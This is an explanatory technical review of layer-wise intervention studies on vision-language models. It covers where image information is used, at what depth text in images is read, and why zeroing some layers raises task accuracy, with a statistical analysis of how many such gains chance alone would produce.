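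The average removes the picture from what the words can read at that layer. If μ_V is the average value vector, the image's contribution to the attention sum at a text position i becomes

Σ_j a_ij μ_V = (Σ_j a_ij) μ_V, with j running over the image positions.

This is a multiple of one fixed vector, whatever the picture shows. But the image tokens' residual streams change only by the addition of constants, so the next unpatched layer can still get information about the picture from them.

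Chowdhury and colleagues patched cumulatively in two directions. The forward sweep starts at layer 0 and adds later layers one at a time, which tests how late the model can start using the image. The backward sweep starts at the last layer and adds earlier ones, which tests how early the model can stop. They measured accuracy on another 100 questions and looked for the largest block at each end that kept the drop in accuracy within a chosen tolerance. In the 36-layer Qwen2.5-VL-3B, patching was often harmless at both ends, but accuracy broke down as the patched blocks approached roughly layers 14 to 21. Patching the text tokens lowered accuracy at almost any depth.

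That band does not hold for every task. Shi and colleagues tested the same model and found that its TextVQA score fell from 77.8% to 59.3% without the image in the last four layers, and to 22.0% without it in the last eight (layers 28 to 35), which are far above the band. This fits Chowdhury and colleagues' own results. At a tolerance of 3%, patching saved about half of the computation on POPE, which tests whether objects are present, but only 17% on TextVQA, which requires reading, because far fewer layers could be patched safely.

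The values used to replace the image tokens also affect the map. In forward sweeps, Chowdhury and colleagues found that zeros and random noise did more immediate damage than averages, especially on ScienceQA. With zeros, the early layers would have looked more important. The extra loss probably occurs because zeros and noise are unlike any inputs the model saw in training, since averages remove the same picture-specific information with less harm.

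They then patched both blocks at once and tested the model on full benchmarks, where losses often exceeded the tolerance. Even at a 1% tolerance, ScienceQA accuracy fell from 75.2% to 65.3%. At 5%, POPE fell from 87.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing yes or no. GQA, a test of compositional questions about images, fell from 60.0% to 31.6%. TextVQA fell from 77.3% to 18.2%, but that figure is doubtful because the reported computation is the same as at 3%, where the model scored 72.5%. Under the selection rule, a higher tolerance can only add layers, so with equal computation the two settings should have patched the same layers.

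The small sample is one likely cause of the losses. On 100 questions, an accuracy of 77% has a standard error of about 4 points, which is roughly as large as a 5% tolerance. Combining the two blocks creates another problem, which adding more questions would not fix.

### Why cumulative and single-layer maps differ

An invented model has six layers, numbered 1 to 6. The words can pick up the answer from the image at layer 2 or layer 4, and either layer alone is enough. The table shows whether the model still answers correctly after a researcher removes the image in three ways.

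| Layer | Removed at this layer only | Removed here and at all later layers | Removed here and at all earlier layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
| 2 | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
| 3 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 4 | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| 5 | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| 6 | Correct | Correct | Wrong |

The single-layer map is blank, although the answer depends on the image. Removing the image from a given layer onwards points to layer 2, while removing it from the input up to a given layer points to layer 4. All three maps are accurate and describe the same model. In a cumulative map, only a change in the result from one layer to the next indicates a location. For example, the model fails in the layer 1 row of the middle column, even though layer 1 passes no information on.

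The example also shows that layers that are safe to patch in two separate sweeps may not be safe to patch together. In the backward sweep, layers 3 to 6 are safe to patch, and in the forward sweep, layers 1 to 3 are. But patching all six layers leaves the model with no image. Chowdhury and colleagues also chose their two blocks separately, so redundancy between layers could account for some of their losses.

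Palacios and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same questions. They scaled the scores so that 1 is the full model's score and 0 is its score with no image at any layer. When they removed the image progressively from the input upwards, scores reached 0 around the middle of the stack. When they removed it from five neighbouring layers at a time, scores fell most around layer 8 in the 32-layer LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 12 in InternVL2-8B and layer 16 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, progressive removal therefore brought scores to 0 at about twice the depth of the most sensitive window.

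They also separated two things a layer might do with an image: pass its information to the text and refine the image tokens. Blocking attention from the text to the image prevents only the first, while bypassing the layer prevents both. In the OneVision model, blocking attention at layers 6 to 12 did no harm, but bypassing those layers did great damage. These layers seem to prepare the image for later use without passing its information to the text.

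Such preparation may matter less in other models. In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) replaced the image tokens at a later layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with those from an earlier layer, leaving the text tokens unchanged. The captions kept almost the same meaning, however large the gap between the layers. They saw similar trends in LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL3-8B. Replacing the text tokens instead made the captions steadily worse as the gap grew. If the image tokens change so little in meaning, a peak in an image-token map for these models probably marks where the text tokens take in information from the image tokens, and is weak evidence of where the model analyses the image.

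### Setting the image tokens to zero

In *Where Does Vision Meet Language?*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) set the vectors at the image positions to zero at one chosen layer, testing seven VLMs on six visual question-answering benchmarks. Accuracy fell sharply at several layers within about the first 20, but zeroing the vectors beyond layers 18 to 20 made little difference. They conclude that the models combine image and text at a few specific layers and then rely mainly on text. In four models, including LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-Next, accuracy fell again at a late layer, such as 29. They call this a review layer and compare it to a person glancing back at a picture before deciding. The Qwen models had no such layer.

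How to read this map depends on whether the image positions stay at zero after the masked layer. If they do, all later layers lose the image too, because each layer passes its vectors to the next, and the map is cumulative. Masking at layer 29 would then remove the image from fewer layers than masking at layer 25, and should do no more harm. The late drop must therefore occur either because the image returns after each masked layer or because the zeros themselves do damage.

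Zeros can certainly disrupt attention. In LLaVA a zeroed token has a key of zero, so its attention score is 0. The softmax function, which turns scores into weights, still gives it a share proportional to e⁰ = 1. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens. If the prompt also has 50 text tokens with a score of 1 each, the text's share of the attention is

50e / (50e + 576) ≈ 0.19.

The other 81% of the attention goes to image tokens whose values are zero, so the module's output is about a fifth of what it would be if those tokens had been deleted. Masking can therefore weaken the model's access to the question as well as to the image, though the loss would be smaller if the text tokens had higher scores.

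Shi and colleagues' deletion results cast doubt on the review layer. When they removed the image from the last eight layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, including layer 29, accuracy did not change on ScienceQA, POPE and SEED-Bench, and fell by 2.4 points on TextVQA. The model may use the image again for some text questions, but it apparently does not need to in general.

### At what depth do models read text?

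Three studies locate optical character recognition (OCR), the reading of text in images, in different layers. Shi and colleagues place it in late layers. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, place it in early to middle layers. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, place it in middle layers for some models and early layers for others. *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) distinguishes the ability to read text from the influence of text in an image on other answers. The first three studies all measure reading, so this distinction cannot explain their disagreement.

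| | Shi and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Steinberg and Gal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL, Phi-4 and InternVL3.5 |
| What they change | The image's keys and values at one layer | The image tokens' vectors at one layer, which later layers inherit | A "text" component of the vectors at all positions, which later layers inherit |
| What they measure | Whether the text in the answer changes | Whether the text in the answer changes | Accuracy on text questions |

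Shi and colleagues used the same model as Li and colleagues and also built their text images from words on blank backgrounds. The studies differ mainly in the intervention. When Li and colleagues swap the image tokens at layer 5, for example, the model computes the layers above from the new vectors, so the swap changes the image tokens in those layers too. Their map is therefore cumulative, unlike Shi and colleagues' map.

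Suppose the model read text only at layer 22. Shi and colleagues' method would show a single peak there. Li and colleagues' method would give a 100% change rate for swaps at layers 0 to 22 and 0% for swaps at layers 23 to 27. Li and colleagues group the layers into early (0–9), middle (10–18) and late (19–27). The average change rate would be 100% in the early and middle groups but only 44% in the late group, because four of its nine layers are at or below layer 22. These averages would suggest that the model reads text in the early and middle layers, although it does so only in a late one.

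This probably explains most of the conflict. Li and colleagues take a high change rate to mean that the layer itself uses the visual information, but with their intervention, a later layer could equally be the one using it. The fall in the change rate from one layer to the next would be a better guide to where the information is used. If their text curve drops steeply around layer 22, the two studies agree.

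The two methods may also differ in which tokens attend to the swapped image. Shi and colleagues say they swap the image during decoding, when the model produces its answer. If the question's tokens have already attended to the original image by then, the method cannot detect information that passes from the image to the answer through the question. Zhang and colleagues found that this was the main route in LLaVA models and that it began in the first few layers. Li and colleagues' swap would affect that route, so some of the sensitivity they found in early layers could be real.

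Steinberg and Gal also used a different model and a different measure. They took photographs containing text, made copies with the text painted out, and recorded the difference between the model's vectors for the two versions. They used principal component analysis to find the few directions along which these differences varied most. At layer 17 of Qwen3-VL-4B, a single direction explained 72.9% of the variance. They then removed up to ten of these directions from the vectors at every position and measured how far accuracy fell. Removing directions computed by painting out boxes that contained no text lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, so the effect depends on the text rather than on the editing of the photographs.

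Qwen3-VL-4B was most sensitive at layers 16 to 20 of 36, Phi-4 at layers 3 to 9 of 32, and InternVL3.5-4B at layers 2 and 3 of 36. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the difference comes from how the image enters the model. Phi-4 and InternVL3.5 receive all image features at the input. Qwen3-VL uses a design called DeepStack, which adds further image features at layers 0, 1 and 2, and Steinberg and Gal propose that this delays the reading of text.

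Other results fit this explanation poorly. Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5 also receive the whole image at the input, but Shi and colleagues' deletions show that both still need it well past their middle layers to read text. The smaller Qwen3-VL-2B uses DeepStack, but its largest loss is at layer 26 of 28, far later than in the 4B model. DeepStack also adds its last features at layer 2, so more than a dozen layers of delay remain unexplained.

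The early-layer result for InternVL3.5 may not be specific to text. Removing one direction at layer 2 lowered text accuracy by 68.0 points, but it also lowered accuracy on spatial questions from 69.2% to 25.0% and on general questions about photographs from 64.0% to 42.0%, so the model seems to have lost much of its visual ability. Removing five directions at layers 19 to 22 lowered text accuracy by 73.2 points and changed the spatial, counting and general scores by less than 4 points each. Steinberg and Gal treat layers 19 to 22 as a control, but these layers are a better candidate than layer 2 for where the model handles text specifically. They are also at about the same relative depth as the sensitive layers in Qwen3-VL-4B. However, the result is fragile, since removing three directions from the wider range of layers 17 to 24 lowered text accuracy by only 29.9 points.

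The layer with the largest loss also depends on the kind of text. It often changed when Steinberg and Gal applied the directions learned from photographs to two other benchmarks.

| Model | Text in photographs (EgoTextVQA) | Mixed text (OCRBench) | Infographics (InfoVQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B (36 layers) | Layer 18 (−69.6) | Layer 30 (−30.8) | Layer 4 (−22.0) |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (28 layers) | Layer 26 (−62.4) | Layer 26 (−20.0) | Layer 26 (−72.0) |
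| Phi-4 (32 layers) | Layer 8 (−44.3) | Layer 1 (−4.0) | Layer 10 (−18.0) |
| InternVL3.5-4B (36 layers) | Layer 2 (−75.3) | Layer 2 (−69.0) | Layer 17 (−29.0) |

In Qwen3-VL-4B, the peak moves from layer 4 to layer 30 even though the model and the type of intervention stay the same. Some of these peaks may mean little, such as the one for Phi-4, where the loss is 4 points. But the larger shifts are as big as the differences between the three studies, so giving a single layer number for "text reading" is misleading even within one model.

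The form of the answer could also shift the peak. Ghosh and colleagues deleted the image after a chosen layer and compared answers of different lengths on the same images. Single-token multiple-choice answers held up fairly well when the image was deleted early, while captions required it until much deeper layers. Transcribing text may be demanding for a similar reason. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) reports that Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL transcribe text with a small set of attention heads, which overlaps with the set used for general copying, and that the models use these heads repeatedly as they write. Open-ended reasoning differs in that Qwen3-VL depends on the image most in its intermediate layers and during the first few tokens of its reasoning, according to *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026).

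Answer length cannot explain why Shi and colleagues disagree with Li and colleagues, since both groups asked the model to write out the word. It also cannot fully explain why text reading comes last in Shi and colleagues' order. Grounding peaks four layers earlier, even though the coordinates of a box usually take more tokens than a single word.

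## Interference layers: when switching off a layer raises accuracy

In the invented heatmap described earlier, zeroing layer 2 raised accuracy on counting and chart reading but lowered it slightly on geography. A layer is an *interference layer* for a task if removing it raises accuracy on that task, so layer 2 is an interference layer for counting and chart reading. Liu and colleagues call such a layer a task-interfering layer. The same layer can interfere with one task and support another.

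Removing a redundant layer, by contrast, hardly changes accuracy. Garcia gives an example from GPT-2-Medium, an older text-only model. Removing layer 5 lowered mean accuracy across several benchmarks by only 1.6%, and on two of them it made no difference. Removing layer 0 lowered the mean by 18.0%.

A layer could also harm every task, and removing it would then improve the model overall. Such layers should be rare, because training adjusts each layer to reduce errors over all the training data and could shrink a useless layer's output towards zero. In Liu and colleagues' colour scheme, a redundant layer's column is pale, a generally harmful layer's column is entirely red, and an interference layer's column has red cells among pale or blue ones.

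Liu and colleagues report that 54.1% of MMMU tasks gained more than 5% in accuracy from zeroing the attention of some single layer of LLaVA-Next. For Qwen2-VL the share was 75.6%, though it is unclear whether that figure covers MMMU alone. A task counts as showing interference if any one layer produces the gain, so some tasks would count by chance. Other tasks gained nothing at any layer, and their rows in the heatmap are mostly blue.

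The 5% threshold is low for tasks this small. With 30 questions per MMMU subject and a base accuracy of 40%, one more correct answer is a relative gain of 8%. If the 5% means percentage points, two more correct answers are enough. The share of 54.1% does not match any whole number of the 30 subjects (16 would be 53.3% and 17 would be 56.7%), so Liu and colleagues probably also counted broader groupings, whose questions overlap with those of the subjects.

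### Choosing a layer with TaLo

Liu and colleagues found these gains by trying every layer on the same questions they used to measure the gain. To test whether the gains carry over to new questions, they built TaLo (task-adaptive layer knockout), which uses a few questions from a task to choose a layer, then switches that layer off for the rest.

TaLo draws a probe set of 10, 15 or 20 questions and measures the unmodified model's accuracy on them. If the model gets them all right, TaLo draws another set. TaLo then zeroes the attention of one layer at a time and measures accuracy again. If zeroing one layer raises accuracy more than zeroing any other, TaLo keeps that layer's attention zeroed for the held-out questions. Liu and colleagues in one place describe the probe questions as unlabelled, but the method needs the correct answers to compute accuracy.

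Ties must be common, because accuracy on ten questions can only change in steps of 10 points. Suppose the unmodified model answers three of the ten correctly, and zeroing any one of layers 6, 13 and 31 raises this to four. TaLo adds five more questions (half the original number) and tests again, then adds another two or three (a quarter). If the layers still tie, it chooses the one with the highest index, here layer 31, because pruning studies such as the one by Gromov and colleagues found later layers easier to remove.

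Liu and colleagues say in their appendix that the same rule applies even when zeroing a layer never improves accuracy on the probe questions. That would mean zeroing a layer without any evidence that it interferes. In the main text, they say they keep the original model unless a layer's effect is statistically significant, but they do not name a test.

The table shows the average change in accuracy on held-out questions, in percentage points.

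| Model | Tasks | 10 probe questions | 15 probe questions | 20 probe questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-LLaMA3-8B | 10 | +3.91 | +5.36 | +2.74 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 10 | +1.67 | +1.39 | −0.34 |
| InternVL2-26B | 8 | +3.16 | +2.43 | Not reported |

Qwen2-VL lost accuracy on three of its ten tasks with 10 probe questions, and on five with either 15 or 20. Its average change with 15 was positive only because accuracy on ScienceQA's maps questions rose 16.6 points; the other nine tasks lost 0.3 points on average. LLaVA-Next lost accuracy on only two tasks, both with 20 probe questions (1.5 points on image emotion and 3.6 on technology and engineering). Both models gained least with 20 probe questions, although more questions should help TaLo find a better layer.

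The largest gains come from very small tests. LLaVA-Next's best result in the main comparison is on physical geography, where accuracy rises 10.4 points, from 31.0% to 41.4%. These percentages match 9 and 12 correct answers out of 29, so the gain is apparently three answers. Qwen2-VL's gain of 16.6 points on maps matches seven more correct answers out of 42.

Liu and colleagues also chose tasks on which the models did poorly, because they wanted to show that removing a layer can help and did not claim that it always does. The main results include two of MMStar's six capabilities, mathematics and instance reasoning, on which LLaVA-Next gained 2.5 and 4.2 points with 10 probe questions. The average gain over all six capabilities was 0.3 points, which is a better estimate of how much TaLo would help on a task that nobody had selected in advance.

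Liu and colleagues compared TaLo with LoRA and OFT, two methods that fine-tune a small set of weights, on mathematics and instance reasoning. All three methods were given the same few questions. Accuracy on instance reasoning, averaged over the three probe sizes, was 54.0% for the unmodified model, 55.6% with LoRA, 56.0% with OFT and 58.3% with TaLo. TaLo also had the highest accuracy on mathematics, though the differences were smaller. It took about 200 seconds per task, somewhat less than LoRA and about a tenth as long as OFT. Liu and colleagues write that fine-tuning often failed to beat the unmodified model, but in their table it beats the unmodified model every time. The comparison also favors TaLo, because these are the two MMStar capabilities on which it works best.

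### Zeroing a second layer

If several layers interfered with a task independently, removing two of them should help more than removing one. Liu and colleagues kept the chosen layer zeroed in LLaVA-Next, tried zeroing each of the other layers with it, and selected the best pair. The table compares the results with the single-layer changes given earlier, both with 10 probe questions.

| MMStar capability | Layer chosen | Change with one layer zeroed | Second layer chosen | Change in the two-layer test |
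|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse perception | 1 | −2.9 | 6 | −3.8 |
| Fine-grained perception | 15 | +0.9 | 29 | −0.5 |
| Instance reasoning | 11 | +3.8 | None found | +1.0 |
| Science and technology | 31 | +1.0 | None found | +0.5 |
| Logical reasoning | 1 | −3.8 | 8 | −3.8 |
| Mathematics | 6 | +2.9 | 13 | −3.8 |

Switching off a second layer never helped, and on mathematics it turned the gain from the first into a loss. Liu and colleagues conclude that interference layers are sparse. Another possibility is that a small probe set is a poor guide to which layer to switch off, and that a second search over 31 layers adds another chance of choosing the wrong one.

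The instance-reasoning row supports this second reading. The search found no partner for layer 11, so both columns should describe the same intervention, but one shows a gain of 3.8 points and the other 1.0. The implied base accuracies also differ (53.8% and 55.2%), so the held-out questions probably differed too. A different draw of questions can therefore change the result by almost 3 points, which is as large as most of the gains on MMStar.

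Liu and colleagues repeated the layer selection 50 times on resampled questions for mathematics and instance reasoning, and the choices clustered in a different part of the layer stack for each task. This suggests that the choice is not arbitrary, although samples from one pool of questions overlap and so vary less than fresh questions would.

### TALE: larger gains in text-only models

The best evidence that removing a layer can raise accuracy comes from text-only models. Naim and colleagues used 500 to 1,500 questions to choose layers, compared with TaLo's 10 to 20, and measured the results on separate questions. They found that the choice of layers stabilized once the selection set exceeded 500 questions.

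Their method, TALE (task-aware layer elimination), tries removing each whole layer, including its MLP, and permanently deletes the one whose removal gives the highest accuracy. It then repeats the search on the smaller model until accuracy falls about 8% below the original. The researchers keep the most accurate version found along the way. Most of the improvement usually comes from the first deletion.

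The largest gains were in mathematics. Removing one layer raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 39.0% to 59.0% on GSM8K-Hard, a selection of school arithmetic problems with more than five premises each, and from 54.9% to 59.9% on MMLU. The best layers to remove depended on the task. For mathematics they were mostly early or middle layers, such as Llama's layer 3, while removing later layers helped more on tests of knowledge and common sense.

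The gains shrank when Naim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the task before applying TALE. Deleting layers then added 0.6 points on MMLU instead of 5.0, and 1.7 points on Winogrande (a test of common-sense pronoun resolution) instead of 2.8.

*TAPIOCA* (Sharma, Naim and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, examined this pattern directly. The team trained a small 12-layer transformer to continue straight lines, f(x) = ax + b, from a few example points, with a and b between −1 and 1. On new lines from the same range, TALE could not delete any layer without increasing the error. On lines with a and b between −2 and 2, deleting layers lowered the mean squared error from 0.0405 to 0.0344. On the original range, however, the same pruned model's error was about 1,500 times the full model's.

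The same thing happened in a large model. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems. The fine-tuned model scored 87.5% on MATH500, a test of similar problems, and TALE deleted no layers for that test. On MMLU, however, deleting layers raised accuracy from 36.7% to 44.1%, and on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) from 83.7% to 86.7%. Some of the MMLU gain may be recovery of accuracy lost in fine-tuning, since Naim and colleagues measured 54.9% for the original model, though with a different scoring method and perhaps different questions.

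Sharma and colleagues conclude that a layer can be useful on familiar inputs and harmful on unfamiliar ones. In the small transformer, unfamiliar lines pushed the internal vectors further apart than usual, and the distance grew from layer to layer. Deleting the layers that TALE selected brought the distances back towards normal. When they reversed the training and test ranges, deletion increased the distances, which again moved them towards normal, so the benefit does not come simply from making the vectors smaller.

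### Gains from removing image tokens

Shi and colleagues found small gains on MMMU when they removed the image tokens from the last layers of VLMs. The largest was in LLaVA-1.5-13B, which rose from 35.4% to 37.2% when they removed the tokens from the last 20 of its 40 layers. In the other three models, the best gains were between 0.1 and 0.6 points, or about one to five questions. Each is also the best result from the four depths they tried, so only the LLaVA-1.5-13B result deserves much attention. It suggests that a weak model can do slightly better on college-level questions without image tokens in the second half of its layers.

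Early layers might also interfere with vision. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 56.8% on a group of object-location tests when the image tokens entered the language model at layer 5, compared with 54.0% normally. But the researchers trained the model for this arrangement, so the result does not show that the early layers harmed the original model. When the image tokens entered at layer 10, the score fell to 52.0%.

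The conflict between tasks was clearer in a version of the model trained so that attention no longer updated the image tokens. Its score on hallucination tests, which include questions about objects that are not in the picture, rose from 61.1% to 62.0%, but its score on locating objects fell from 54.0% to 37.2%.

Keeping every layer and discarding part of the input produced a larger gain. About 30% of the image tokens had nearly the same vectors in every picture, and removing them raised the object-location score from 54.0% to 57.7% without retraining. Removing the same number of other image tokens at random lowered it to 48.5%. If uninformative tokens can lower accuracy this much, zeroing a layer's attention might sometimes help only because it stops that layer from attending to them. The interference would then come from the input, and deleting the tokens should remove it.

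### Why might removing a layer help?

Liu and colleagues conjecture that each layer learns a compromise between the many tasks in its training data. A layer's output may be useful on average but misleading on a particular task, and zeroing the layer removes the misleading part. This would explain why TALE helps less after fine-tuning, since a model specialised in one task needs less of a compromise.

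But interference can arise without conflict between tasks. Sharma and colleagues trained a small transformer only to continue lines, and deleting a layer still helped when the lines were steeper than usual. Naim and colleagues also trained a small transformer on linear functions alone and found layers that lowered its performance. Unfamiliar inputs are therefore at least as good an explanation as competing tasks. The two are hard to separate in a VLM, because the tasks that made up little of its training also have unfamiliar inputs.

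It may also matter little which layer a researcher removes, or even whether the change is a removal at all. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added a small amount of random noise to all the weights of a language model and repeated this hundreds or thousands of times. In large models, many of the altered versions did better than the original on some task, and versions that did well on one task often did badly on others. (Gan and Isola kept the original weights and changed them slightly, whereas Liu and colleagues' noise replaced them.)

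The effect also appears in VLMs. Gan and Isola made 5,000 noisy versions of the language model in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, selected the best 50 and combined their answers by voting. Accuracy on GQA rose from 56.6% to 69.0%. An unknown part of this rise comes from voting, so the rise overstates what a single change can do. Still, the results show that changes other than removing a layer can also raise accuracy on one task and lower it on another. Zeroing 32 layers in turn might amount to making 32 fairly arbitrary changes, a few of which happen to suit the task.

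One way to investigate this is to split the attention output into two parts,

Attn(h) = ā + ã(h),

where ā is its average over the task's questions and ã(h) is the part that differs from question to question. Zeroing removes both. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, made a similar split in the changes that LoRA fine-tuning produces. Across 17 tasks and 18 language models, the constant part alone kept 85% of the improvement on average. They then trained nothing but one constant vector per layer, and mean accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, the same as with LoRA to within 0.1 points.

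Adding a constant vector can therefore be enough to make a model much better at a task. Zeroing a layer does this in part, because it subtracts ā from every question's vector. If subtracting ā alone reproduced the gain, the interference would not come from the layer's processing of the individual question. If the gain appeared only when ã(h) was removed, that processing would be the likely cause.

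Removing a layer might also change how the model words its answers, or which letter it tends to choose, without changing its stored knowledge. This may have happened on several of Liu and colleagues' tasks. Before TaLo, LLaVA-Next scored only 14 to 17% on the maps questions and 10 to 20% on geography of the Americas, far below the 46.1% that random guessing scores on ScienceQA's social science questions as a whole. Such low scores may mean that the model favours wrong letters, or gives answers that the scoring software cannot match to an option. Correcting either problem would raise accuracy without improving the model's knowledge of geography.

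The three sample answers in Liu and colleagues' appendix show a change in style as well. The unmodified LLaVA-Next answers each question in one line. With a layer zeroed, it writes out some working, though in the simplest case this is only a subtraction. The working is invalid in both geometry problems, so the new answers are poor evidence of better reasoning. If the gain comes from writing out steps, the unmodified model should improve by the same amount when asked to write them out.

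Gan and Isola measured how much format can contribute by checking the answers of their best 50 versions of Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K. They found that 19.0 points of the improvement came from questions the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and another 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong. Naim and colleagues' prompt for the same kind of problem also requires the final number to follow a particular marker, so format could account for part of their 20-point gain on GSM8K-Hard. They say all the models were able to follow this instruction, but a model that can follow it may still sometimes fail to. Format can't explain all of TALE's gains, though, because TALE also improved the older Llama-2 models when the researchers scored the options by probability.

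In a VLM, the gains could also come from weaker language priors. If a layer biases the model toward the answer the wording makes most likely, switching it off might make the model rely more on the image. This can't be the general explanation, because TALE's gains occur in text-only models. It also fits badly with Shi and colleagues' MMMU results, where removing the image helped.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
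|---|---|---|
| Compromise between tasks | The layer helps other tasks, and the gain shrinks after fine-tuning on the affected task | The gain survives such fine-tuning |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Gains occur mainly on inputs unlike the training data | Equal gains on familiar inputs |
| Lucky disturbance | Random changes of the same size help as often | Zeroing helps more often on new questions |
| Answer format or option bias | Gains come from unreadable answers or from an overused letter | The gain persists with probability scoring and rotated options |
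| Weaker language priors | Gains occur on questions that require the image | The gain persists when the image is blank |

More than one of these explanations may be right, even for a single cell of a heatmap. Format and option bias are the easiest to check, since this only requires rescoring existing answers or rotating the options. They are also the most plausible explanations for Liu and colleagues' ScienceQA tasks, because the models started so far below chance accuracy. For TALE's gains on MMLU, the best-supported explanation is unfamiliar inputs, because Sharma and colleagues varied how familiar the inputs were and the gains appeared and disappeared as predicted.

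### Sweeping the strength of an intervention

Zeroing a layer compares only two states, fully on and fully off. *FLIP* (Juanico and Atienza, 2026) proposes a stricter test, which varies the strength of an intervention and checks whether the resulting gain is connected to the task. The paper presents this as a way to validate an effect before looking for its mechanism.

Their intervention acts on the vector z that the model produces after its last layer and final normalisation, just before computing a score for each word. It raises every coordinate below a threshold ϑ to that threshold:

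z̃ = max(z, ϑ).

With ϑ = −1, the vector (−3, 0.5, −0.2, 2) becomes (−1, 0.5, −0.2, 2), and with ϑ = 0 it becomes (0, 0.5, 0, 2). Raising the threshold therefore strengthens the intervention. The intervention contains no information about the question or the image.

Juanico and Atienza asked Qwen3-VL-4B to draw boxes around objects in photographs. They tested it on 7,056 pairs, each made up of a photograph and a kind of object, and measured recall, the share of objects for which the model drew a sufficiently accurate box.

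| Threshold ϑ | Change in recall (points) |
|---|---|
| −50 | +0.2 |
| −5 | +2.7 |
| −1 | +4.8 |
| 0 | +5.9 |
| 0.5 | +2.6 |
| 1 | −53.1 |

As the strength increases, recall rises gradually, peaks and then collapses. Other operations at the same place, such as adding a constant, also produce a peak, so Juanico and Atienza require three more results. First, a related ability must improve at the same strengths, and the model did make smaller errors when asked separately to count the objects. Second, the gain must disappear when they shuffle the vector's coordinates, and it did. Third, an unrelated task must not show the same gain, and accuracy on telling left from right stayed near its starting level and then fell.

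The evidence from counting is weaker than it looks. To connect the two abilities, Juanico and Atienza multiply the change in recall by a regression coefficient that relates recall to counting error. The coefficient is about −2 at every threshold, including the one at which the model collapses, so any rise in recall produces a predicted improvement in counting. The model might also have begun to list more objects. Recall does not penalise extra boxes, so this could raise recall and make undercounting less frequent without any improvement in perception.

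Juanico and Atienza also applied the threshold to the outputs of individual decoder layers and did not find the same pattern; at most, some late layers showed part of the effect. This does not refute Liu and colleagues, because raising low coordinates is a different operation from zeroing attention, and Juanico and Atienza did not test tasks on which a layer is known to interfere. But they count shrinking a signal uniformly as a generic disturbance, and zeroing does something close to that to a layer's attention output. By their standard, a gain from zeroing would need further evidence to count as task-related.

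The same kind of sweep would be easy to run on a suspected interference layer. Instead of removing its attention output, a researcher can multiply it by a number α:

h′ = h + α · Attn(h).

The unmodified model has α = 1, and Liu and colleagues' heatmaps show only α = 0. If the layer's output pushes the model toward wrong answers, accuracy should improve steadily as α falls from 1. A jump at α = 0 with no improvement at 0.25 or 0.5 would look more like chance. Recording the share of readable answers at each α would show whether accuracy rises only because the format improves.

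A matched control would subtract the attention output with its coordinates shuffled, which keeps the size of the vector the same. If that raised accuracy as often as subtracting the real output, a disturbance of that size would be enough to explain the gain, and there would be no reason to attribute it to what the layer had learned.

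## How many apparent gains chance alone would produce

Each cell of a heatmap comes from a limited number of questions, so some cells will be positive by chance even if no layer interferes with any task. A map of MMMU's 30 subjects over 32 layers has 960 cells, and a subject counts as showing interference if the best cell in its row is high enough. How often chance produces such a cell depends on how many answers change when researchers switch off a layer.

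### The error in one cell

vLLM's *Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct*, a test report for another VLM, shows how uncertain a score on one MMMU subject is. The model scored 46.7% on the 30 geography questions, with a standard error of 9.3 points. (The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score on an unlimited supply of similar questions.) Across the 30 subjects, the standard errors range from 6.9 to 9.3 points.

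A sensitivity score has a smaller error because the altered and unaltered models answer the same questions. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing such comparisons question by question for this reason. Most answers stay right or stay wrong, and these add nothing to the difference. Call a question a *flip* if switching off the layer turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. If a share f of n questions flip and the net gain is d, the standard error of the score is

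√[(f − d²) / n].

With 30 questions and no real effect (d = 0), the standard deviation of the change in accuracy is 2.6 points if 2% of the answers flip between right and wrong, 4.1 points if 5% flip and 5.8 points if 10% flip. A single question is worth 3.3 points.

Liu and colleagues don't report flip rates, but their results set a lower limit on them, since a net gain of three questions requires at least three flips. On MMStar, at least 1 to 4% of answers flipped for the layers chosen by TaLo, their layer-selection method. On some small ScienceQA tasks, the lower limit was over 10%.

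### The best of 32 layers

We can use these rates to estimate how many interference layers would appear in a model that has none. Suppose a subject has 30 questions and switching off any layer has a 2% chance of flipping each answer, equally often to right and to wrong. A gain of more than 5 percentage points requires at least two more correct answers.

The probability that exactly two answers flip is 9.9%, and both flips are to right a quarter of the time, which gives 2.5%. Three flips, all to right, add 0.2%, and four or more flips add 0.1%. The total is about 2.8% per layer. If the layers were independent, the probability that at least one of 32 reached the threshold would be

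1 − (1 − 0.028)³² ≈ 0.60.

So 60% of subjects would seem to have an interference layer. The table repeats the calculation for higher flip rates. Its last column shows the case where the 32 layers flip so many of the same answers that they amount to only ten independent layers.

| Answers that flip | Chance of a gain, one layer | At least one of 32 independent layers | At least one of 10 independent layers |
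|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.8% | 60% | 25% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 96% | 64% |
| 10% | 18.4% | Over 99% | 87% |

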